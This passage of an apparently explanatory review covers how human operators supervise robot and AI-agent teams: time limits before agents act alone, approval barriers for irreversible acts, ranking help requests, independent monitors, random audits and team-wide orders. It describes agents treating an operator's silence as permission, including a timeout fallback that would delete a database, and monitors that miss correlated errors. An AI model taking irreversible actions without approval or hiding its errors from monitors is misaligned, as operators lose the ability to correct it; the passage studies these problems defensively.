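The software applied these rules before it looked for the best strategy, and it ruled out any act that might lead to a forbidden situation, even several steps later. Prohibitions took priority over requirements, and both took priority over expected value, so Friday would not break a prohibition it could obey, however much that would reduce the wait cost. In one test, ten rules from different users removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations from consideration and cut the time to calculate a policy by 28%.

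Scerri and colleagues proved that if the software finds a policy that obeys every prohibition, an agent following that policy will never break one. The proof covers only events that the model includes, so a rule against getting trapped may fail if a robot's model does not include a door closing behind it. Still, these rules give the operator real control in advance over decisions that arrive when the operator is busy, which choosing a time limit alone does not.

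### When the estimates are wrong

Every time limit depends on guesses about people and machines. The table below shows how the earlier example changes if one guess is wrong.

| What is actually true | Agent acts at once | Human has 2 minutes, then agent decides | Agent waits for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original estimates are right | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Answers take 10 minutes on average | 6 | 5.0 | −90 |
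| The agent's decision is worth −20 | −20 | −2.1 | 6 |

A time limit protects the team from a slow operator but exposes it to a bad fallback, as happened when the research meeting was wrongly cancelled. In the last row, the best limit would be 15 minutes, which is nearly the same as waiting forever because an operator who is present will almost always have answered by then.

The answer rate is the harder of the two to estimate during a run, because it falls when many machines ask at once, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut. If answers take 10 minutes instead of 2, the best time limit in the example falls to 24 seconds, and the value of asking first is less than 0.1 higher than that of acting at once. A machine that has no data on the length of the queue will therefore wait too long when the operator is busiest.

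The method used to calculate when to transfer control can also introduce errors. *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains*, a later study, points out that most earlier methods divided time into steps, which made them slow and their decisions inaccurate. Its own method treats time as continuous and also addresses inconsistencies between the decisions of people and agents. Scerri and colleagues had largely avoided such inconsistencies by assuming that a user who answered was right.

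### Many requests for one operator

Friday planned each decision as if it were the only one. Scerri and colleagues recognised this as a limitation, because a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several software agents that share one person to ask for help. Each agent lacks a piece of information that it may be able to find in old records. At each step, it can search the records or continue with other parts of its task. It can also send a question to the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. If the agent finds the information first, it withdraws the question.

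An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner than an idle one. In one example, the person is available half the time and the records contain the answer half the time. An idle agent should search the records first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer in 50% of cases. An agent with one step of work left should ask immediately and do that work while it waits, so the person has to answer in 75% of cases. A low number of requests is therefore weak evidence that an agent is using its operator's time well.

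Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each question separately is always best. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is even less urgent but which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

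The proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing the operator. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules for asking the operator. Compared with a method that ignored the competition between tasks, it reduced cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

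The method was less reliable when it underestimated how often the person was available. In simulations with four tasks, its average result was still only 0.74% worse than the best possible, but its worst result was 10.3% worse. The method that ignored competition did slightly better with the same error.

In a trial with real software agents choosing suppliers, when the person's time was scarce and searches were expensive, the new method saved an average of 11.2% over the one that ignored competition. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks with widely varying results, although the model predicted a similar saving. The bigger limitation for a robot team is that these agents never act on a guess, so the study shows how to share an operator's attention but not when an agent that gets no answer should fall back on its own decision.

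### Learning when to ask

A machine can learn when asking helps instead of relying on a designer's estimates. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that predicts how much progress it will make alone and how much it would make with guidance from a remote operator. The predictions account for whether the robot seems stuck and how skilled the operator is.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) takes into account the queue of questions waiting for a human expert. A language model answers each question and gives a measure of its confidence. The system then either sends out the answer or passes the question to the expert. It should pass the question on when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the harm from delaying other questions. The harm from delay increases as the queue grows,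 so the system passes on only the questions whose answers have the lowest confidence.

The main experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each question waiting in the queue. According to the paper's formula, the best policy under those penalties never sends an answer for expert review if it has more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue is empty. Whoever sets the penalties therefore decides how many errors the system lets through. The system can't send anything for review when the queue is full.

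The system also gets feedback on an answer only if an expert checks it, and only after the question has waited in the queue. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable, the system may stop requesting reviews, leaving the overestimate uncorrected. To address this, Saketos and colleagues set the system's estimate of the model's accuracy below what its record suggests until enough reviews have come in.

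The tests used mathematics and medical questions, with 20 generated answers to each, and measured confidence by how far the answers agreed. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of two models was still right only 79% of the time, and the smaller one 68%. On these questions, a rule that used the level of agreement without adjustment had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning method. The same rule did fairly well on the mathematics questions, where agreement predicted correctness better.

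These results are strong evidence against relying only on a machine's own confidence to decide when not to ask. They are less informative about time limits, because in the study a question sent to the experts stays in the queue until somebody answers it, and the experts are always right.

### Acts that must wait for an answer

Some acts should never go ahead without approval, however long the agent has waited. If wrongly deleting a database were worth −1,000 in the earlier example, the formula would give a time limit of 505 minutes, or almost eight and a half hours. An operator at their desk would almost certainly answer by then, but if the operator had gone home, the agent would delete the database when the time ran out. Using a larger penalty in the formula only postpones the deletion. To prevent it, the designer has to forbid the agent to go ahead without approval.

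Several 2026 designs for software agents include such a rule. *Guarded Commits* (2026) puts a barrier in front of acts that the software can't cleanly undo, such as merging code into a protected branch, and records the person's decision there. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), an expired time limit doesn't count as approval. The question stays open and goes to the agent's superior, which can ask for clarification or reassign the work. Unrelated work continues in the meantime.

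An agent that is forbidden to do something still needs to know what to do while it waits for an answer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each approval a deadline, after which the system follows a preset safe default. For the database, that default is to leave it alone. In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the system can check whether anyone is there to answer, so an unattended agent stops spending money instead of waiting forever. Both papers describe designs without giving evidence that they prevent accidents, but the designs avoid Friday's mistake of treating silence as permission to guess.

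A late approval can be dangerous too, because a robot's surroundings may have changed since it asked. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets an agent continue with other tasks while it waits for approval. It stores the exact details of the proposed act and, if a person approves, carries out exactly that act. A robot would still have to check its surroundings before acting.

Scerri and colleagues suggested letting the agent decide first and the user reverse the decision afterwards for actions that are easy to undo. That would suit a search robot choosing between two short passages, since the operator could call it back after losing only a few minutes.

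Choosing a fallback is hardest when waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A drone that is running out of battery inside a building has to come down somewhere, even if it has no permission to land. A robot carrying the only medical kit may find two people bleeding badly and be unable to contact a medic. If it does nothing until someone answers, one of them may die. The people who send in the robot have to choose its fallback beforehand, knowing that it may be wrong for the casualties it finds.

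## Choosing which matters reach the operator

A plan for who decides, and for how long, is useful only once someone has noticed that a decision is needed. An operator supervising four robots can notice much of the trouble directly, but in a team of a hundred, the members have to detect and report it themselves. The software then needs a way to choose which reports the operator sees first.

### Why the operator can't watch everything

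An operator who looks at pictures from 100 robots in turn, for ten seconds each, leaves each robot unwatched for 16 and a half minutes at a time. Some of the pictures may also not arrive. Nguyen and colleagues foresee hundreds of humanoids at a single factory and consider it impractical for them to exchange raw sensor data continuously.

Two operators watching the same screens may also notice different problems. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that records where people look while they supervise several robots, then plays the recording back and asks them what drew their gaze. Gaze patterns differed among participants.

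Even when people can see every robot, they may divide their time badly. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) analysed another 16 people doing the maze task from Crandall and Cummings's 2007 study. Teams of eight robots again scored lower than teams of six, although an operator with eight could have left two outside the maze. Only three people did anything like that. The others tended to send in too many robots and then had to rush them out in the last minute.

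### Members that look for trouble

The design that Scerri, Sycara and Tambe published in 2004 has the team members watch for three signs of trouble:

- a task that no member has taken on
- a member with nothing to do
- a plan that is taking longer than it should

A team member can detect these signs without knowing the cause. If a robot finds a survivor and no other robot is free to bring a medical kit, the delivery job stays unfilled, and someone may have to decide which other job to drop. An overdue plan may mean a robot is stuck, or only that the passage was longer than expected.

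When a team member detects one of these signs, a small program sends the question to an available human, with a time limit, while the rest of the team keeps working.

This arrangement can reveal a failure that the robot itself cannot report, such as the dead motor that one of the Australian search operators discovered late. A teammate waiting for an overdue plan to finish might have reported the problem sooner. Regular "heartbeat" signals, which Nguyen and colleagues include in their factory example, can also help reveal such failures, because a missing signal serves as a warning.

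Scerri, Sycara and Tambe tested the design on 80 simulated vehicles with two simulated human decision-makers, who took between 5 seconds and 2 minutes to answer. They ran six scenarios ten times each. The vehicles raised around 100 questions per run, and about 20% of them reached a human.

If the answer times were spread evenly over that range, 100 questions would have taken about 52 minutes of each decision-maker's time, and 20 questions about 10 minutes. The design therefore greatly reduced the demand on the humans. But no real people took part, and the experiment did not show that the team got better results or that the 20 questions that reached a human were the ones that most needed a human answer.

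### Showing whether members are in step

Some problems arise between team members and are hard to see by monitoring any one robot. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach built a display for such problems and tried it with Sony's AIBO robot dogs.

Three of the dogs walked in a triangle. The operator drove the leader, and the other two followed at a fixed angle and distance. On the display, coloured dots showed each robot's angle and distance from the leader. If a follower fell behind, its dot moved out of place, and the operator could slow the leader before the follower lost sight of it.

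Nine novices tried the task with three screen layouts, though Kaminka and Elmaliach left out the results of one novice whose failure rate was about ten times everyone else's. On the open course, operators had the fewest failures with the dots and all three cameras. On the course with an obstacle, they had the fewest with the dots and only the leader's camera, perhaps because the other pictures were distracting. One operator who had several serious failures on the open course admitted never looking at the dots.

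In another task, seven other novices had to keep two robots level while the robots pushed a bar across the floor. The novices did better with the dots than with the cameras alone. These trials were small and used only two or three robots, but they suggest that showing how team members stand relative to one another can spare the operator some difficult inference. Kaminka and Elmaliach also suggest using the height of each dot to show a robot's workload instead of its position, so that the operator could quickly see when tasks were unevenly divided.

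### Learning from an operator's own choices

If several members need help at once, the software has to rank them. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, based the ranking on what the operator would have chosen with enough time to look at every robot. Their method has four phases:

1. The operator drives one robot, and the software trains the robots to imitate the driving.
2. The operator looks after four robots and freely chooses which one to drive, while the software records each choice.
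3. The operator moves to twelve robots. The software predicts which one the operator would choose and switches to it automatically.
4. The software uses the operator's new driving to improve the robots.

In the second phase, a small neural network learns to give each robot a score based on its current state. The model assumes that the operator is more likely to choose a robot with a higher score:

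chance of choosing a robot = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the robots

If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, their chances of being chosen are 67%, 24% and 9%. The software adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

When two robots are in trouble and the operator helps the one in greater danger, a simpler method that learns only "helped" or "not helped" would treat the other as needing no help. The formula compares the robots, so it implies only that the other needed less help. In a test with a simulated operator and twelve robots, the model that compared robots picked the same robot as the operator 79% of the time, against 32% for the simpler method.

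Twelve people each managed twelve simulated robots in a video-game maze. The teams scored significantly higher when the software chose which robot the person should attend to than when the person chose. In a demonstration with real hardware, one of the researchers operated at most three small robots.

Swamy and colleagues point out that the method can only be as good as the choices it copies. It also scores each robot without regard to the others, which suits robots in separate surroundings but not a team whose members depend on one another. For example, a stuck Husky matters more when a Spot deeper in the cave needs its relays. For questions from software agents, Wang and colleagues proved that no method that scores each question separately is always best, except when only the person can answer and none of the agents has other work to do. In that case, the person should take the most urgent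 question first.

### Ranking by failure, uncertainty and risk

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, ranked robots by their condition instead of by an operator's habits. Their best method puts them in this order:

1. **Failure:** robots that have already failed and can't continue, for example because they have fallen over.
2. **Uncertainty:** robots that don't know what to do. The software trains several neural networks on different parts of the data and measures how much their proposed actions disagree.
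3. **Risk:** robots that are likely to fail soon, according to a network trained on earlier failures.

When a person becomes free, the software assigns them to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. They must stay with that robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. Robots with a priority of zero get no help, even if someone is free. For an initial period, failed robots also have zero priority, so that people spend their time teaching the others.

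Hoque and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated robots with 10 software supervisors. Over three tasks, the method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision as the methods they compared it with. It also did best when two people helped four real robot arms push cubes, but only by a small margin. The arms had only four possible pushes, so the software measured uncertainty by how evenly a single network divided probability among them. This may partly explain the small margin, because people often choose between equally good actions, and a network trained on their varied choices can divide probability evenly even when the robot needs no help.

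The ranking is designed to get tasks completed, so its order is questionable for safety. It puts a robot lying on its side ahead of one about to fall down a staircase. That makes sense if the fallen robot is losing work and the other would damage only itself. If a rescue worker were on the stairs, the operator should see the robot about to fall first. The method also assumes identical, independent robots and supervisors who immediately understand each robot's situation, so it would need substantial changes for a mixed team.

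### What has replaced these methods

Researchers now combine the two ideas on real robots. *ARMADA* (2025) describes software that detects failures on several robots at once and calls a person to help. The system gathered more than twice as many examples of human help as a single robot did in the same time. Those examples are useful for training, but their number gives little information about the failures the software missed.

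*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator walked among the robots, reset their tasks and pressed a key when one needed help. A teleoperator then took over that robot through a virtual-reality headset. A model learned from the key presses to predict when a takeover was needed, much as Scaled Autonomy learned from its users' choices. The model could then call the teleoperator itself, but the floor operator kept watching and could still force a takeover.

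After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four tasks. Those figures describe the whole training method, so they don't show how reliable the predictor was. The predictor learned what normal work looks like from periods when the robots ran by themselves, so if the floor operator overlooked a failing robot, its failure could have entered the data as an example of normal work.

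Other methods estimate whether a person's help would be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, an exploring robot learned from records of how much past interventions had helped. In live missions, this reduced unnecessary alerts, made exploration more efficient, and helped novices without making experts do worse. For teams with several operators, *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes a method that sends each failure to the person expected to handle it best, considering skill, urgency and current workload. The method left robots idle for less time than random assignment did, though random assignment is a weak baseline.

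A robot's first call for help can go to another model instead of a person. In *VLA Handover* (2026), a robot runs a small model that turns pictures and instructions into movements, and it switches to a larger model on a server only when failure is likely. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a robot that kept handing over a knife instead of a peeler, even after the software reworded the instruction. A second model guided the gripper to the peeler and then gave control back. Such a takeover has a time limit and ends early if it makes no progress or the robot moves unsafely.

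These systems save the operator's time, but they also make decisions that the operator may never see. Constant human monitoring is still in use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, includes a comparison method in which people watch the robots and decide for themselves when to take over.

### Should the software suggest or decide?

Scaled Autonomy switched its users to another robot automatically. Crandall and colleagues had tested both automatic switching and a gentler approach, and reached a different conclusion. They used data from their maze experiment to compute which robots an operator should attend to in each minute. Their model predicted that operators of eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed this schedule.

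Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the screen. In one, they chose robots unaided. In another, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In the third, the software chose for them when they pressed "Next", although they could block its choice of a particular robot.

The scores did not differ significantly. Participants took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot when the software chose it than when they chose unaided, partly because they had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't picked. The prediction also failed because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15.

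Eight of the twelve participants liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked the automatic choice least, although it lowered their perceived workload. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such a model should guide the operator's attention rather than dictate it.

Swamy and colleagues found almost the opposite in a pilot test, where highlighting confused people and they preferred automatic switching. Their software had learned each user's preferences, which may have made its choices easier to accept. It also chose among twelve robots instead of eight. Neither study shows which approach generally gives better scores.

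Safety is still a reason to favour Crandall's conclusion, regardless of scores. An operator who can ignore a recommendation can look at a robot that the model failed to flag. If the software completely controls the view, nobody can correct that omission.

### Problems the operator never sees

The main objection to all these designs is that software that selects what the operator sees can hide its own errors. A robot that mistakes a ledge for solid floor may be confident and send no request. If the whole team shares a faulty map, every member may report no problems. According to *HECTOR* (2026), no universal measure reliably predicts whether a plan will remain sound once the robots start carrying it out.

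*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives an example from banking software. An AI agent judged 60 cases and got 21 wrong. The researchers then applied a rule for passing doubtful cases to a person. It selected two cases, and the agent had been wrong in both. A reviewer who saw only those two would have found no false alarms and might have thought the rule excellent, even though the other 19 errors (90%) would have gone unseen.

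Reporting more to the operator also means more false alarms, which take up the operator's time. Suppose software checks each of 100 robots once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of harmless cases. Those 6,000 checks an hour produce about 60 false alarms, which take up half of the operator's time at 30 seconds each. If there are also six real problems an hour and the software catches them all, only one alarm in eleven is real, and an operator may soon stop taking alarms seriously. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation for software agents, where a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

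The warning system in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a statistical method to keep the chance of a missed alert below a limit the user sets. It starts from situations that a person has marked as errors and measures the distance from each one to the nearest other one. It uses these distances to calculate a radius, then warns whenever the robot's situation comes within that radius of a known error. With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, the radius is the 95th smallest distance. With fewer than 19 examples, the method can guarantee the 5% limit only by warning all the time.

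A stricter limit means a larger radius and usually more false alarms. The guarantee covers only situations in which the person would have raised an alarm, so it does not protect against dangers that people fail to recognise.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a detector that limits false alarms instead. The detector learns from successful runs and warns when a new run looks more unusual than nearly all of them. It needs no examples of failure, but it sets no limit on missed problems. Both guarantees assume that new situations resemble the earlier data. Worn parts, drifting sensors, or an aftershock in a collapsed building could break that assumption.

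### Random checks and independent monitors

One reply to the objection is to show the operator a random sample of the cases that the software classified as harmless. In the fraud example, checking a random ten of the 58 cases that the rule did not send to the operator would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes spot checks on whether people still understand research done by AI, includes a similar calculation. If 25% of the work would fail a check, 17 random checks give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the same chance requires 459 checks, which would take an operator nearly four hours at 30 seconds each. Random checks can therefore reveal that a filter is failing badly, but they are a poor way to find a rare, dangerous mistake before it does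 harm.

A targeted check is often better than a random one at finding an individual error. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer searched company accounts for planted errors. When it could look up only one line, it picked the faulty one 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

But targeted checks can't show how often the filter fails elsewhere, because the cases they cover aren't typical. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that even people's success rate on the cases they review may depend on the selection rule, since a more selective rule may send them harder cases. An operator with time for ten extra checks an hour might therefore use most of them on suspicious cases and two or three on randomly chosen ones, to estimate what the filter misses.

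A separate monitor can also raise alarms, so that a robot's report is not the only source. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), measures whether a robot's planned actions keep changing erratically from one moment to the next. It also uses a model that interprets video to check whether the task is progressing, which can reveal a robot whose actions are consistent but wrong. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a proposed action will lead to, so the warning can come before the robot carries it out.

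How much a monitor adds depends on how independent it is of the robot. If a robot fails to report 10% of its problems and a monitor misses 10% for unrelated reasons, only 1% escape both, but if they miss the same problems, 10% still do. The false alarms add up in either case, so a monitor that repeats the robot's mistakes gives the operator more work and no extra protection. A monitor that uses the robot's cameras will probably be affected by any fault in them. A fixed camera in the building or an observer on foot is more likely to catch what the robot missed.

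## Giving orders and limits to the team as a whole

If twenty robots each reach a flooded corridor, the operator may have to answer the same question twenty times, however well the software ranks the requests. The operator can avoid this by closing the corridor to the whole team beforehand with one order. Such orders save the operator's attention, but a mistake in one can affect every member of the team.

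### From waypoints to plays

The simplest order is a waypoint, a position on the map that one robot should go to. An operator who searches a building by waypoints has to decide every robot's next move. Other kinds of order leave more of that work to the team:

- A goal states a result, such as having searched the building, and lets the robots decide how to achieve it.
- A play is a ready-made team manoeuvre that the operator calls with a few settings, such as which building and how many drones. Software assigns the members and fills in the details. The name comes from team sports, where players rehearse moves that the coach can call.
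- A priority tells the team what to do first when it can't do everything.
- A standing limit applies whatever the current goal is. It may be a no-go area, a budget of money or energy, or a list of acts that always need approval.

Playbooks inspired the system that Taranta and colleagues built for OFFSET, DARPA's programme on urban swarms. The system's plays, called tactics, combine simpler robot behaviours, so a person who can't program robots can still put together a new tactic.

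### The OFFSET command system

The other OFFSET team's system also uses tactics. One commander used it to direct about 100 mixed vehicles, at mostly moderate estimated workload. Adams and colleagues describe what happens after the commander picks a building in virtual reality and calls the tactic "Surveil".

A program called the dispatcher looks near the building for a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras, which can see the walls, and one with a downward-facing camera. The drones can be of any make. Each drone plans its own route, flies above the rooftops and trees, and descends when it arrives. If a drone's battery runs low, another can automatically take over. If the tactic fails, a synthetic voice tells the commander.

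The commander can name individual vehicles, name a labelled group, or let the dispatcher choose. Naming individual vehicles gives the most control but takes the most time.

Before a mission, planners arrange tactics into a plan and test it in a simulator. A tactic can start with the mission, after earlier tactics finish, or when the commander gives a signal. The typical plan was to survey the town, use the findings to locate a target, and then secure it. Planners split the survey into regions with separate signals so that fewer drones would cross paths on the way out and back. One signal from the commander could approve the next step for dozens of machines.

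Automatic assignment didn't prevent traffic jams. In a launch watched by visitors, the plan needed only eight tactics to send out all 91 vehicles, but many then blocked one another. The vehicles usually clear such jams themselves if the commander waits. If they can't, the commander can "nudge" a vehicle, which makes it move a set distance before it plans a new route. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in early, which added to the workload. After 35 minutes, 74 of the 91 vehicles had been in action.

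Collision avoidance also depended on the radio network. Taranta and colleagues point out that two neighbouring vehicles in the other team's system could exchange messages only if both had a working link to the base station, and buildings sometimes blocked those links. The vehicles built by Taranta and colleagues could exchange messages directly.

### From waypoints to auctions underground

Teams in the Subterranean Challenge changed their methods between rounds. At the tunnel event in August 2019, the CERBERUS operator told each robot where to go and how to get there. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, the operator's job later became coordinating the group.

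Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, describe the same change in the Australian-led CSIRO team. Its robots could explore by themselves at the tunnel event, but the operators preferred waypoints, which the team had tested more. Waypoints need a good radio link, and the operators lost much of their time to radio faults. At the next event, in February 2020, the robots mostly explored by themselves and came back into radio range to share their data. After sharing it, they often failed to return to the area they had been exploring and bunched up near the entrance.

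The team then let the robots divide the work by auction. A robot keeps a short list of tasks it plans to do, and each task is worth less the longer it takes to complete. For a new task, it bids the value that the task would add to its list:

bid = value of the list with the new task − value of the list without it

Suppose every task is worth 10 points, minus 1 for each minute until it is done. Robot A is heading for a task two minutes away, and a new task lies one minute beyond that. A would finish the new task after three minutes, so it bids 7. Robot B is idle but five minutes away, so it bids 5. A wins the new task even though it is busy, because it can finish it sooner.

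The robots broadcast their bids and all apply the same rules to pick the winner, so the auction works without the base station. When the operator calls one robot home, another can take over its tasks. Two robots that are out of contact with each other may do the same task, and they reconcile their records when they regain contact.

The operator influences the auction by drawing regions on the map. A region can change the reward or priority of the tasks inside it, for the whole team or for chosen robots. The software treats a higher priority as an infinitely larger reward, so the operator doesn't have to guess how many points a task deserves. It also means a forgotten region can keep attracting robots as long as it contains tasks. Hudson and colleagues found the tool powerful but hard to use, and began working on simpler ways to do common things, such as assigning a task to a single robot.

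*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes a lighter method that Team MARBLE used. Each robot announces its goal and the travel cost of reaching it. If a teammate has a nearby goal with a lower travel cost, the robot moves to the next goal on its own list. If the messages don't get through, both robots go to the same place. The method worked well in simulation, but in competition the team had too few robots running to see much benefit, and sharing maps helped more.

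MARBLE's main aim had been autonomy, but Biggie and colleagues report that as the final approached, the team found particular areas where direct control improved results. In the final, the operator spent most of their effort on problems the robots couldn't solve themselves, which was possible only because the other robots carried on without supervision. Team-level autonomy therefore made manual control more useful by freeing the operator to help the robot that needed it.

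### Standing limits

A limit should hold even where a priority would give way to a higher one, so designers shouldn't rely on priorities alone to enforce it. Operators of the CSIRO robots could use regions to block off dangerous places by changing the value of the tasks inside them, but that alone wouldn't stop a robot from driving through a region to reach a task on the far side. To create a true no-go area, the route-planning software also has to treat the region as off limits.

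A shared budget is hard to enforce because members spend at the same time. Suppose ten software agents share a budget with $100 left. Each checks the balance, sees enough for an $80 job and starts work, so together they spend $800. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve the money before it starts, or the operator has to give each one its own allowance. Allowances also work for robots that are out of radio contact, but one robot may use up its energy allowance while another has plenty left.

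Rules that require approval work best for rare actions, because each action adds a request to the operator's queue. For common actions, the operator can instead give one approval that covers a defined area and period, much as the OFFSET commander's signal released all the tactics in one region.

Any limit covers only what its author foresaw, and the author may set it incorrectly. At the tunnel event, CSIRO's robots had trouble with low-hanging lights because their settings overstated a vehicle's height, an error that earlier tests hadn't revealed. At the next event, the navigation software ruled out crossing a barrier that one of the large tracked robots could have climbed, which closed off part of the course. Both errors made the robots too cautious and lost points, but an error that makes robots less cautious than intended is more dangerous.

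### Manual, automatic and mixed command

*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compared three ways to command 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people. Participants also had to judge whether items the searchers found came from a missing person's backpack.

In one version, the searchers chose where to look and the participant only judged items. In another, the participant controlled how much the searchers could decide for themselves, and searchers assigned to an area stopped when they finished it. In the mixed version, the participant could send searchers anywhere, but searchers that would otherwise have been idle chose a new area themselves. Eighteen people each completed four ten-minute trials in the main experiment.

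| Measure | Searchers decide | Participant decides | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers sat idle | None | 18% | None |
| Simulation steps to judge an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |

When the searchers worked alone, they covered the most ground but spent too much time in unpromising places. Participants directed them better but couldn't keep up. Some didn't notice that searchers had finished, or had trouble finding the idle ones on the screen. The mixed version found about as many people with less work for the participant. It also had the highest calculated chance of success, about 57%, based on where the missing people probably were and how thoroughly the searchers looked there.

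An earlier experiment with 12 participants found no significant difference between the versions in the number of missing people located. For the main experiment, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers and halved their chance of spotting things, which made it more important to look in the right place. So the benefit of human direction depended partly on how slow and unreliable the searchers were.

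Participants also often made the mistake of sending searchers from far away when others were closer. This supports the OFFSET arrangement, in which the commander normally says what to do and where, and the dispatcher picks nearby vehicles.

### Dividing the work among several operators

*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) defines three jobs by how the effort each requires grows with the number of robots. A commander gives orders to the whole team, operators control individual robots, and coordinators handle robots that depend on each other.

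People who control individual robots can each have a fixed group, or they can share all the robots and help whichever one needs it, like staff in a call centre. Lee and colleagues tested both arrangements with pairs of people and 24 simulated search robots. People with a fixed group of 12 searched a somewhat larger area than those who shared all 24, but they found no more victims.

In theory, a shared pool should have done better than fixed groups. If two people are each busy 80% of the time, requests arrive at random, and answers vary in length but average 30 seconds, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of two minutes with fixed groups and about 53 seconds with a shared pool. The wait is shorter with a shared pool because neither person sits idle while requests are waiting.

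However, someone who helps an unfamiliar robot must first work out where it is and what it was doing. If that adds three seconds to each answer, the average wait in the pool rises to almost two minutes, and if it adds five, to almost four. The participants in the experiment were probably in this position, since earlier tests had shown that 12 robots were already at or beyond one person's limit. A shared pool is more promising when people have time to spare and the software gives them a quick summary of each robot's situation.

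### MOSAIC and the supply drones in Ukraine

More recent systems let the operator place objectives on a shared map. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tested one in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. Fast scout robots were to explore, and slower "scientist" robots with instruments were to follow and take measurements. Each robot calculates what an objective is worth to it:

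value = reward for the type of objective − penalties for distance and battery use

A robot leaves an objective alone if a teammate has registered a higher value for it. It also plans a few steps ahead but gives later steps less weight, so it doesn't reserve something that a teammate could do sooner.

The operator can change the objectives for the whole team, send one robot to a chosen spot, or drive it by hand. In the test, the operator also kept several robots from entering the same risky area, which the formula didn't account for.

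Water damaged one of the five robots before the final 40-minute mission. It was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to place the rock objectives by hand. The other four kept working, and the two scientists completed 14 of 17 measurements. This is good evidence that dividing work by ability helps a team keep working after it loses a member.

The results for the operator's workload are less encouraging. The operator was busy for 78% of the mission, spending 31% of it driving robots, 27% monitoring and 20% troubleshooting. That leaves little time to handle an emergency, even though there were only four robots and geologists chose the exact measurement points. Oberacker and colleagues recommend a separate person for driving, and they next aim to have two or three operators run about ten robots.

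The test also showed how a sensible setting can have an unwanted effect. After the wheeled robot had slipped on wet ground for days, the team set a high penalty for its long drives. The robot then preferred objectives close to its position near the starting point. It followed the setting exactly, but the mission got fewer measurements from farther away.

Ukraine's army uses a simpler form of group control. According to *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian news site Texty that cites the Defence Ministry, an operator marks an area on the map and software plans routes that keep several supply drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only for the last part of the flight.

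The ministry reports that one battalion doubled the amount of cargo it delivered within a month of adopting the system, though other changes may have contributed. A person still flies the last part of each trip, so the drones must arrive far enough apart for the operator to handle each one. If each drone needs two minutes of manual flying, one person can handle at most 30 an hour, however many the software can guide.

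### Orders in ordinary language

Language models can translate a spoken order into a plan for a team, so the operator wouldn't have to use menus. Oberacker and colleagues decided not to use one for coordination because existing methods need a constant connection to outside computers, which their robots wouldn't have.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American company MSBAI, describes a design in which a language model only turns a person's request into a structured record with explicit units and makes no important decisions. A separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits and can refuse it, whatever benefit the other software predicts. The company has used the design to coordinate 200 simulated aircraft, but its value for real mixed teams has not yet been shown.

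Keeping the rules engine separate from the language model is sound because a model that misinterprets an order may also misjudge whether its own plan is safe. But the rules engine can catch only forbidden actions. If the operator asks for a search of the north block and the model picks the wrong building, the drones may search it without breaking any limits, which delays help for the survivors.

### Checking an order before the team acts

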